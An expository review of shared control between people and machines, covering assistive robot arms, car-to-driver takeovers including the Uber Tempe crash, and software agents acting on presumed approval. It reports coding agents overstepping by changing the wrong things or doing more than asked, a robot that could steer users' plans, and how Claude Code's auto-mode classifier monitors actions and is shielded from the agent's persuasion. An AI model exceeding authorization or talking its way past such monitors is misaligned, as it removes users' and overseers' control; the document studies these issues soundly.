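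Twenty-four people used a joystick to move the arm to a can of tomato paste, in five pairs of attempts. In the second attempt of each pair, α was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and participants didn't know which. After each pair, they rated statements about the second attempt, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Ratings fell as α rose. Even when α was 1, the arm moved only while the participant pushed the joystick, and at a speed the participant chose, but the participant no longer controlled its direction.

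Raising α shortened the arm's path and weakened participants' sense of agency. Across the rated attempts, longer paths went with a stronger sense of agency (a correlation of 0.52), but because α affects both, this isn't independent evidence that shorter paths conflict with a sense of agency. In some attempts with a high α, the path was close to the shortest possible and the participant's sense of agency was still above the neutral midpoint, so the trade-off isn't always severe.

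Participants then set α themselves with a dial while grasping a bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54% of 192 attempts, around 1 in 20%, and 0 in 5%. These settings are weak evidence that people want an equal split, because the dial started at 0.5 and in two-thirds of attempts people never changed it during the task. Collier and colleagues suggest that using the dial may have taken too much attention.

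Collier and colleagues also propose measuring the angle between the operator's command and the command the arm carries out, which software could track during use. When the operator in the earlier example pushes straight ahead and the arm moves 3 cm per second to the left and 9 ahead, the angle is about 18°. Software could reduce α when the angle stays large.

Most of the participants were under 30, and Collier and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to people with disabilities, the main intended users of assistive arms. They cite an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used an arm for three weeks, either steering it by hand or letting it work autonomously. The autonomous mode took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

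### A robot that went against its user's plan

Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas (2019), in *Rebellion and Obedience*, tested what happens when a robot predicts a person's next move and deliberately does something else. The robot was handheld like a power tool, but its tip moved by itself. Users had to copy a pattern of black and white blocks on a large screen. They pointed the tip at a block, pulled a trigger to pick it up, and released the trigger to place it.

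They first trained a model on 912 moves that 16 people made while the tip stayed still. The model used four seconds of gaze data to predict which block the person would pick up or where they would put it. Because people often look at the destination before picking up a block, the model also used how long they had looked at matching places in the pattern. Random guessing would have been right at most 25% of the time.

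| Time before the action | Correct prediction of the block picked up | Correct prediction of where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 88% | 93% |
| 0.5 s | 72% | – |
| 1 s | 58% | – |
| 1.5 s | – | 80% |
| 3 s | – | 64% |

Twenty new people then used the robot in three modes, in random order. In the follow mode, the tip moved toward the predicted target. In the rebel mode, it moved toward the target predicted to be least likely, and in the random mode, toward a random target. Participants knew only that the robot would try to help. After each mode, they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire that includes a question on frustration. The analysis covered 18 people because gaze tracking was faulty for the other two.

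Participants were more frustrated when the robot rebelled than when it followed. The text gives the p-value as 0.19, but the table gives .019 and marks it as significant, so the text appears to have a misplaced decimal point. At .019, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if the modes had no effect. The random mode didn't differ significantly from either of the others. The mode had no significant effect on overall workload or blocks completed per minute.

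The main result shows that going against a predicted intention is more frustrating than going along with it. It doesn't show that following a prediction is better than moving at random or keeping still, which wasn't one of the rated modes. With 18 participants, the study could also have missed smaller effects on workload and speed.

In the rebel mode, some people kept correcting the robot, while others began to follow its lead, and one found following easier because it required less thought. A robot could use this tendency to follow to steer people toward a different plan. The tendency also makes the accuracy of predictions harder to measure, since a prediction can come true because the person gave in.

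In *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022), Mayol-Cuevas explains that the researchers measured frustration because participants who guess what a researcher hopes to find may adjust their answers, but frustration is harder to hide. If people get annoyed when a robot avoids the target it predicted they wanted, the prediction was probably right. He also describes cases in which a robot should disobey its user, such as a smart drill that refuses to drill into a water pipe.

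### Delay in teleoperation

Anticipation is more valuable when the operator is far away. Suppose video from the arm takes half a second to reach the operator, and commands take half a second to get back. If the arm is heading for the jar at 10 cm per second, it moves 10 cm during those delays, plus whatever it covers while the operator reacts. Software next to the arm can respond much sooner. Delay increases L, the loss from failing to act early, which lowers the threshold c/(c + L) from the previous section, so the arm should act at a lower probability.

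But delay also makes prediction harder. The operator is responding to an old picture, so the software has to compare each command with what the operator saw at the time, not with where the arm is now. It also has to predict further ahead to make up for the delay. Prediction accuracy for picking up blocks with the handheld robot fell from 88% to 58% over one second, even with no connection delay.

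Delay also makes a wrong guess last longer, because the operator's objection takes a second to have any effect. It is therefore a better reason for the robot to slow down, or to make a move that suits several goals, than to commit to one.

### Showing the plan first

An operator can object sooner if they can see where the arm is about to go. Brooks and Szafir (2020) tested this in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* with 27 people who wore augmented-reality headsets while using a robot to grasp four objects on a table. One group saw no information about the robot's plans. Another saw a sphere around the object the software predicted they wanted, once that object's probability passed 50%. A third saw the sphere and images of the gripper along its planned path.

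Everyone first steered without assistance, then used the robot with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99, in random order. People needed an average of 89 control inputs per successful grasp without assistance, 85 with α at 0.25, 65 at 0.5 and 44 at 0.99. The improvement at 0.25 wasn't significant. The table shows the effect of the displays.

| Display | Share of the movement without user input | Predictability (1 to 5) | Usability (0 to 100) |
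|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.2 | 63 |
| Goal only | 39% | 2.3 | 65 |
| Goal and path | 58% | 3.2 | 77 |

Only the display of both goal and path significantly changed how much people let the robot do and how predictable they found it. Usability didn't differ significantly. Knowing the goal may not be enough because an arm sometimes has to move away from an object before grasping it, which looks like a mistake to someone who can't see the rest of the path.

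The study supports showing the path, but it counts letting go of the controls as acceptance. It didn't test whether people noticed more of the robot's mistakes, and a convincing picture could make them less careful. Brooks and Szafir say that seeing the robot's path might change the path the user wants to take. A display also can't restore the control over direction that people lost in the experiment by Collier and colleagues.

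Showing the goal first could be especially useful when people control an arm with their eyes, because looking at something doesn't always mean wanting it. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) quotes someone from an earlier interview study who could look at the interviewer while thinking about the bottle behind them. When objects are close together, a small tracking error can also select the wrong one.

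Fischer-Janzen and colleagues studied a system in which the user selects an object by looking at it and the robot then completes the task. They surveyed people with severe motor disabilities, their families and medical professionals online, and had people without motor impairments try a physical robot. Both studies used a Wizard of Oz design, in which a person secretly does part of the software's job. One aim was to find out how long a user should have to look at an object before the robot treats it as selected. If the robot highlighted the object and paused before moving, a user who had only glanced at it could look away in time, but every intended selection would take a little longer.

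## Handing control between car and driver

A car at highway speed can't pause as easily as a robot arm can while its user looks away from the wrong bottle, and a driver who isn't ready can make things worse by grabbing the wheel. Before requesting a takeover, the car's software should therefore estimate whether the driver can manage one in time.

### When the driver has enough time

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation in all conditions). At Level 2, which includes Autopilot and Super Cruise, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road, so the driver may do something else but must take over within a limited time when the car requests it.

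Rangesh, Deo and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Alert Humans to Take-Over Controls*, give a simple condition for a safe handover:

takeover time + margin < time to collision

Takeover time runs from the request until the driver has their eyes on the road, hands on the wheel and a foot on a pedal. The margin is the time the driver then needs to steer or brake. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if nothing changed. If the condition fails, the car should come to a safe stop by itself.

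Suppose a car traveling at 25 meters per second (56 mph) detects a stalled truck 150 meters ahead, so the time to collision is 6 seconds. The designer has set the margin at 3 seconds.

| Driver | Predicted takeover time | With the margin | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 2 s | 5 s | Request a takeover |
| Reading a magazine | 4 s | 7 s | Stop by itself |

Braking at 5 meters per second squared, the car needs 62.5 meters to stop, so it has to start braking within 3.5 seconds. This deadline also applies when the driver is attentive. If they haven't taken over by then, the car should brake, even though the truck is still 2.5 seconds away. Otherwise, a single wrong prediction could cause a crash.

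The estimated time to collision can also be wrong, because the car's record of the vehicle ahead may be missing or late, as Wang and Zhou found in some openpilot recordings. Stopping in a traffic lane risks being hit from behind, so a designer can't make the margin very large just to be safe.

### How long takeovers take

Some of the best real-road evidence comes from Gershon, Mehler and Reimer's *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*. The researchers lent each of 14 drivers a Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month. Over 5,514 miles of use, the system requested an immediate takeover 265 times, for reasons such as a construction zone or a fault. The researchers analyzed the 187 cases where the driver's eyes and hands were visible and Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds.

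Drivers took an average of 2.4 seconds to resume steering if both hands were off the wheel, and 1.8 seconds if at least one hand was on it. At 30 meters per second, a car travels 18 meters in the extra 0.6 seconds. The researchers didn't assign people to keep a hand on the wheel, so some of the difference may come from when drivers chose to do so. The takeovers were also fairly mild, since in 89% of them the car kept controlling its speed and the driver only had to steer.

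The request drew drivers' eyes from the road. The share of glances at the road fell from 83% in the five seconds before the request to 68% in the five seconds after, while the share at the instrument panel rose from 8% to 27%. Gershon and colleagues think drivers were looking for the reason or checking whether the system was still on. A message that explains the request could therefore use up some of the time it was meant to save, unless it appears close to the driver's view of the road.

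Drivers take longer to take over when they are doing something else. Rangesh and colleagues had 89 people drive a Tesla for about an hour each under controlled traffic conditions. While Autopilot was on, the participants texted, read, counted coins or did other tasks until a sound signaled them to take over, which they did 1,375 times in total. Their hands usually took longer to return than their eyes or feet. Texting, phone calls, reading and counting coins all led to longer takeovers. These tasks also delayed the driver's foot, although none of them involves the feet, so the delay seems to come partly from switching attention.

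People with their eyes closed or looking at their lap took over quickly, but Rangesh and colleagues explain that these people were only pretending to be asleep, so the result isn't evidence that a car could safely wake a sleeping driver and hand over control.

### Predicting the time for one driver

The handover condition needs an estimate for this driver at this moment, so an average is of limited use. Rangesh and colleagues trained a neural network on the output of three cameras that recorded the driver's face, hands and feet. It used two seconds of data to predict separately when the eyes, hands and foot would be in place, and the latest of these three times was the takeover time.

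On test data, the predicted takeover time was off by an average of 0.91 seconds. The network's error was much smaller for when drivers would look at the road (0.25 seconds) than for when their hands would reach the wheel (0.81 seconds). Information about the drivers' hands was the most useful input, especially what they were holding, since a phone or a book shows what the driver is doing. Training on all the available data rather than 90% of it reduced the error only from 0.94 to 0.91 seconds, so more recordings of the same kind would probably not help much.

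An average error of 0.91 seconds uses up almost a third of the 3-second margin in the example, and some errors are larger. Errors also tended to be larger for activities that led to long takeovers, when time is shortest. A designer could allow for this by using a cautious estimate, such as the time within which 99% of similar drivers would respond, instead of the most likely time.

The problem still looks hard in more recent work. *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which 520 takeovers took between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds. In the paper's own experiment, 57 people in a driving simulator did memory tasks of varying difficulty while the car drove at highway speed. Each person received nine takeover requests, each one seven seconds before the car would reach two crashed vehicles.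 The measured takeover time ended when the driver turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed a pedal by more than 10%.

After each takeover, participants rated how demanding it had been and how capable they had felt. The researchers subtracted the demand rating from the capability rating to get the driver's perceived spare capacity. A model that predicted takeover time from this number alone was off by an average of 0.94 seconds and explained 13% of the variation. A model that used 13 facts about the driver, such as age, driving experience and trust in automation, explained only 1%. Combining the two was not significantly better than using spare capacity alone.

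When Liang and colleagues averaged the takeover times at each level of spare capacity, the averages fell almost on a straight line:

average takeover time = 3.01 − 0.33 × spare capacity

On this line, a driver whose rated capability exceeded the rated demand by two points would take about 2.35 seconds to take over. The close fit is a little misleading, because averaging removes most of the differences between individual takeovers. On an error measure that penalizes large mistakes more heavily, the spare-capacity model's error was 1.22 seconds, only slightly better than the 1.31 seconds or so from always guessing the overall average.

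There is also a practical obstacle, because a car would need to know the driver's spare capacity before requesting a takeover, and participants rated theirs afterward. Traffic density influenced those ratings most, and a car can measure it, but the next strongest influences were anxiety about takeovers and trust in the system, which are harder to measure. The experiment therefore shows that spare capacity would be worth estimating, but it doesn't show that a car can already do so.

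Body signals may help a car predict how well a driver will take over. In *Measuring and Predicting Drivers' Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 32 people played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car until it reached its limits. The best model used data from the 9 to 14 seconds before a takeover, with a peak at 11 seconds. Skin conductance was the most important signal for predicting how well people took over, followed by heart rate. A car would have to measure these signals continuously, because it can't go back and collect them once a hazard appears. Participants were 26 years old on average, and models that adapted to the individual driver looked promising, so a general model may not suit older drivers.

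### A fast takeover can still be a bad one

All of these times measure when the driver starts to control the car, not how well they do it. In *Safe Control Transitions*, Greer, Deo and colleagues measured the largest change in speed and the largest distance from the center of the lane in the five seconds after a request. They used recordings from a test track where the Tesla had been driving at 30 mph.

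Distracted drivers tended to change speed more, as if overreacting. But takeover time was only weakly linked to the change in speed, and it was not correlated with how far the car strayed from the center of the lane. Observers' ratings of how ready each driver looked before the request were only a slightly better guide to lane position. One reason for the weak results may be that some drivers braked to a halt, which counted as a large change in speed although it could be a sensible response. Greer and colleagues call the results inconclusive. For now, the handover condition can rule out some takeovers that would be too slow, but meeting it doesn't show that a takeover will be safe.

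Helping the driver after the request may matter as much as predicting better before it. In a second experiment by Han and colleagues, a red box flashed around the side mirror when another vehicle was about to enter the driver's blind spot. Drivers were less likely to hit that vehicle with the warning than without it. Only 12 people took part, but the warning addresses a real problem, because a driver who has just avoided one hazard may not have had time to look for another.

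### Drivers learn the timing of the alerts

The driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to stay attentive at all times, and the car issues reminders when its sensors suggest otherwise. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 first-time users of partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. If Autopilot detected no turning force on the wheel, it showed a message and a flashing blue light, then added one beep, then two. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed the car and became unavailable for the rest of the drive.

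The recordings contain 3,858 reminders. Over the month, drivers responded to them faster, and fewer reminders escalated. Drivers also spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more, so they triggered more initial reminders. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the reminders escalated. Reminders still reached the final stage 16 times.

Software that estimates a driver's readiness from past responses to reminders can overestimate it. A driver who nudges the wheel within a second of every reminder would look increasingly ready while paying less attention to traffic. Responding to a reminder requires only a nudge, whereas a real takeover requires the driver to understand what is happening. A car could tell whether the driver is paying attention only by observing where they look between reminders.

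### The one-second delay in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself on a mapped route, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the car's data.

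| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | 44–45 mph | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking, without an alert |
| 0.2 s | 40 mph | The suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
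| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator takes hold of the steering and turns left |

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 meters per second squared or changing the braking more abruptly than a set limit allowed. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take control. If the danger remained, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

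The delay was deliberate. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber was concerned that its unfinished software would detect hazards that didn't exist and make extreme maneuvers. A false alarm at 45 mph can cause a rear-end crash. But Uber's solution relied on the operator to deal with true alarms, and nothing in the design checked whether she could, so the pause lasted one second whether or not she was watching the road.

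Video shows the operator looking down toward her phone for an extended period, then looking up about a second before the impact. Uber's procedures told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and the car had a camera pointed at the driver's seat. If the software had applied the handover condition, it would have found that 1.2 seconds was too short for almost anyone. Drivers in the Super Cruise study took 1.8 seconds on average, even with a hand on the wheel and a request to take over. But the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, because she could have seen the pedestrian earlier without help from the car.

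The one-second suppression probably mattered less than the four seconds before it. Judging from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 meters from the woman when the suppression began. If it had started braking then, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, because its limit on abrupt changes kept the brakes from reaching full force quickly. The larger failure was in prediction. Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing.

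The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk and insufficient state oversight. It also criticized Uber for switching off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system drove, without fully replacing them. These findings describe a design with poor safeguards. They are not evidence that Uber meant to shift blame to the operator or that the software predicted she would intervene.

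After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, allowed more abrupt braking and let the car brake to reduce the force of an impact. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. When the company ran the new software on the sensor data from Tempe, the simulated car started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

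### Autopilot's last second

Uber's car kept control while it waited for the operator, but a car can also rely on its driver by giving up control. In June 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, described 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

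A driver who learns of a hazard at that point can't do much about it, since none of the average takeover times above is under a second, even before adding a margin. These last-second exits were therefore useless as handovers. They could only have been safe if the driver was already watching and had begun to respond. Level 2 requires this of drivers, but Tesla's own reminders imply that designers can't count on it.

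In the crashes with video, NHTSA found that the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. The crashes therefore look more like failures of supervision than cases where the driver had no time to react, and a design that let supervision lapse for so long is harder to defend.

The average doesn't show why Autopilot switched off before a particular crash. Automation may stop because it has reached a limit, because emergency braking has begun, or because a driver has braked or steered at the last moment. The average therefore doesn't establish that Tesla programmed Autopilot to switch off just before a crash so that it could blame the driver, although some people took the finding as evidence of this. Switching off so late also wouldn't exempt a crash from NHTSA's reporting order, which covers crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use at any time in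 the previous 30 seconds. To establish intent, investigators would need evidence from the design process, such as the software's rules for ending control and the engineers' stated reasons for them.

### Steering that stays on when the driver joins in

With both Uber's pause and Autopilot's exit, either the car or the driver has control. The car and driver can also share the steering. A driver passing a truck might steer toward the far side of the lane to get a little more room. Some cars treat this as a takeover and stop steering, while others keep helping.

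IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes how four manufacturers' systems responded to manual steering at the time. Tesla's stopped keeping the car in the lane, and the driver had to switch it back on. General Motors' also stopped, but could restart by itself once the driver had returned to the center of the lane and stopped steering. Ford's and Nissan's stayed on and let the driver choose the position within the lane, which the institute calls cooperative steering.

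Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with these systems. The owners watched videos of an empty highway, a pickup with a trailer driving close to the lane line, and the same pickup swerving in and out of its lane. They then said what they would do with the system on.

| Situation | Would steer to one side, compared with owners of other systems | Would keep both hands off the wheel, compared with owners of other systems |
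|---|---|---|
| Empty highway | 36% more likely | No significant difference |
| Pickup close to the line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Pickup swerving | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

The table compares owners of cooperative systems with other owners, after adjusting for how often people drove hands-free or what they would do without the system. Its hands-off figures can make that response sound more common than it was. When the pickup was swerving, about 10% of Tesla and General Motors owners said they would keep both hands off the wheel, compared with about 5% of Ford and Nissan owners. Most people in every group said they would have both hands on it.

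One explanation is that drivers avoid steering if they then have to switch the system back on. If so, the design reduces interventions without making them less necessary. But people chose which car to buy, so the groups may have differed from the start, and drivers who say they would steer may not do so. An experiment that gave similar drivers the two kinds of steering in the same car would be much more convincing.

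Designers have defended automated steering that switches off when the driver steers as a way to prevent mode confusion, in which a driver is mistaken about what the system is doing. The survey suggests that this design may instead cause mode confusion. In all four groups, most owners thought their system stayed on while they steered. A Tesla owner who believes this could nudge the wheel to avoid a truck, let go, and expect the car to keep to its lane even though the automated steering has switched off.

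Mueller and colleagues note that some cooperative steering systems stay on but resist the driver so strongly that people complain of fighting them, much as people fought the robot arm that was reaching for the wrong object. Some manufacturers make the resistance strong at first, so a brief touch has little effect, then reduce it quickly if the driver keeps turning, which soon gives the driver control. The system uses the driver's persistence as evidence of what they want, so it doesn't need to predict it.

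### Failures without a warning

All of these arrangements are harder to use safely when the car doesn't detect the hazard, because it then doesn't send the driver a request to take over. Engineers call this a silent failure, and the only safeguard at Level 2 is a driver who notices it.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether a display could help drivers notice silent failures. In a simulator, 48 people each experienced six of these failures, such as when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. One group had no display, a second saw colored boxes on the windshield around objects the car had detected, a third saw the car's planned path as a green line, and a fourth saw both the boxes and the line. The displays gave no direct warning, so drivers had to notice that a pedestrian had no box or that the green line ran through the pedestrian.

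Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher on a seven-point scale than drivers with no display. Those who saw both the boxes and the path reported less awareness than those who saw only the boxes, perhaps because the combined display was cluttered. The path raised trust by about 16 points on its own and about 21 points with the boxes, on a scale where answers ranged from 0 to 91.

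This higher trust may not be a benefit. People gave these ratings after the car had failed to detect a hazard, so the path display raised their trust in the system when they had reason to trust it less. A driver who trusts the car because its plan looks clear may check the plan against the road less often.

Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the analyzed events, and none of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether they did. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect effect, in which the displays were associated with greater awareness, and greater awareness with more successful takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may feel more aware for that reason. Only 12 drivers used each display, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

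The conditions made more difference than the displays. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds later when the hazard was initially hidden. These are large delays, since the average takeover came only 1.1 seconds before the end of the event. A designer who relies on the driver to catch silent failures should test the display at night and with hidden hazards.

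### When a car may resist the driver's input

So far, whenever the driver has acted, that action has taken priority over the car's. International rules mostly require this, with an exception when the driver's action would itself cause a crash.

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, covers driver assistance at Level 2. It requires that drivers be able to override the system or switch it off at any time, which fits their continuing responsibility for the driving. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, where the driver may have been reading a moment earlier. Its rules on override are more detailed:

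- Steering by the driver overrides the system's steering once it passes a threshold of force and duration. The threshold must depend partly on whether the driver is attentive.
- Braking by the driver overrides the system if it slows the car more than the system is doing.
- Pressing the accelerator may override the system's control of speed.
- The system may reduce or suppress the effect of any of these inputs if it has detected an imminent risk of collision due to the input.

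Suppose a driver hears a takeover request, looks up from a book and swerves away from a truck ahead, toward a car in the next lane. The last rule allows the system to weaken or block the swerve. Because the override has already begun, the system has to predict only its consequences, not what the driver will do. But if the sensors have mistaken a reflection for a car, the system could block the one movement that would have avoided the truck.

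The exception applies only to a collision risk that the driver's input creates, so it doesn't allow a car to refuse a takeover merely because its software rates the driver as unready. Readiness instead affects the steering threshold: an inattentive driver may have to turn the wheel harder or for longer before the system yields. This protects against an accidental knock from someone reaching for a bag, but it slows the response when a distracted driver has noticed something the car has missed.

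Regulation 157 also requires the system to keep driving after a normal takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the system may begin a maneuver to minimize risk, such as stopping, but only once ten seconds have passed since the request. In an emergency, it has to brake or steer by itself without waiting. A fixed ten-second wait is cruder than a prediction for each driver, but it doesn't depend on a model that is typically wrong by almost a second. A car could still use such a model to make the request earlier when the driver is absorbed in a book.

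## Software agents that act on presumed approval

A software agent can usually pause between steps for as long as its user needs, whereas a car that needs its driver has only seconds to get an answer. Before each click or command, the agent can ask for approval, proceed without asking, or stop. But a long task can take hundreds of steps, and asking at every one would demand too much of the user's attention, so most agents presume approval for many of them.

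Agents that decide for themselves often proceed when they should ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on routine maintenance work, such as deleting outdated files or restarting a service, with nobody approving individual actions. Some instructions were precise, while others referred only to "the old one" when several things fit that description. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. The agents were barely more hesitant when a mistake would have affected a shared live system, where asking matters most. Many of the instructions were vague on purpose, so errors are probably less common in ordinary use.

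### PlowPilot

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* reports a live trial of PlowPilot, a browser extension built on an earlier agent, CowPilot. CowPilot highlighted each proposed action for approval and let users step in at any point. PlowPilot prompts the user only when an added model predicts that an intervention is likely.

Sixteen people each did ten assigned tasks and ten of their own choosing, then rated the agent on six seven-point scales. Their ratings were 36.8% higher on average than earlier ratings of CowPilot. The average rating for whether the agent made them faster rose from 4.05 to 5.25.

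The comparison is weak because the earlier ratings came from a different session and mostly from different people. Only four of the 16 participants had used CowPilot. The researchers combined them with the 12 newcomers after finding no significant difference between the groups, but a test with four people in one group would miss most differences. On two of the six scales, the reported p-values seem to be between 0.01 and 0.05, which many researchers would consider significant.

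The paper credits the whole gain to anticipating interventions, since nothing else in the agent changed. But PlowPilot also asked fewer questions, and the trial had no version that asked just as rarely but at random moments, so users may have just preferred fewer interruptions. This is plausible because the predictor caught only about a fifth of interventions in offline tests. An agent that relies on it would go ahead at most of the steps where its user would have stepped in. Usefulness ratings also don't measure how many unwanted actions the agent took.

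### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a period when the agent asked for approval before each such action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

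Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. The data fit this explanation, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who disliked the agent may have stopped using it before they became experienced. An interruption rate of 9% doesn't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

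The table gives the most common reasons for interrupting, from a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude itself sorted into categories.

| Reason | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
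| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The last three reasons account for 19% of interruptions, and none of them is an objection to what Claude was doing. Even the largest category includes both corrections and facts the user hadn't mentioned. If an agent predicts that its user will interrupt to run the final tests personally, it should finish its current step and hand over the work, since changing its approach would be pointless.

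Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and requested approval for an action in only 11%.

### A classifier in place of the user's approval

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the steps:

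1. Claude may read and search files without a check, and may do whatever the user's narrower standing rules permit.
2. It may also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those changes later.
3. The classifier checks everything else, including commands and web requests. A fast filter, told to block when in doubt, looks first. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the case before deciding.
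4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over the decisions.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that Claude can't talk the classifier into approving something. The drawback is that if Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked the job up or guessed.

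Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

### Predicting the click and judging what the user authorized

Predicting whether a user will click "approve" is easy. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A program that always predicted approval would therefore be right 97% of the time, but it would never block anything.

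A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back on some requests. A plan gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste, and more information than a typical permission prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most permission prompts show only the raw command on a single line.

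Some software learns from past approvals when to ask for permission. In a test of *Hedwig* (2026), a simulated user who approved 95% of requests got fewer checks on low-risk plans. Fixed rules kept the checks for risks such as changes to security-sensitive files. These rules matter because an approval can be a poor guide to what a user wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, and that what a user permits an agent to do can differ from what the user intended.

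Auto mode's classifier is supposed to judge what the user authorized. Its instructions treat anything Claude chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job", and Claude finds the job with the most similar name on a shared computer cluster and tries to delete it. A model that predicts whether users will click "approve" would predict approval, because users approve almost everything. Auto mode's classifier should block the deletion, because the user never identified that job and it may belong to a colleague.

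Auto mode ignores the broadest permissions, even though users gave them explicitly. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. If a user once allowed all Python programs to avoid being asked about a harmless one, that doesn't mean they agreed to one that deletes a database.

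### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

For its August 2026 comparison, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
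|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both these testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

However, the testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. People may approve a deletion in a practice project that they would refuse at work.

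Fatigue also explains only part of the result. Even early in a session, testers blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and this fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Most of them probably weren't reading the prompts closely, didn't understand the commands, or saw nothing at stake.

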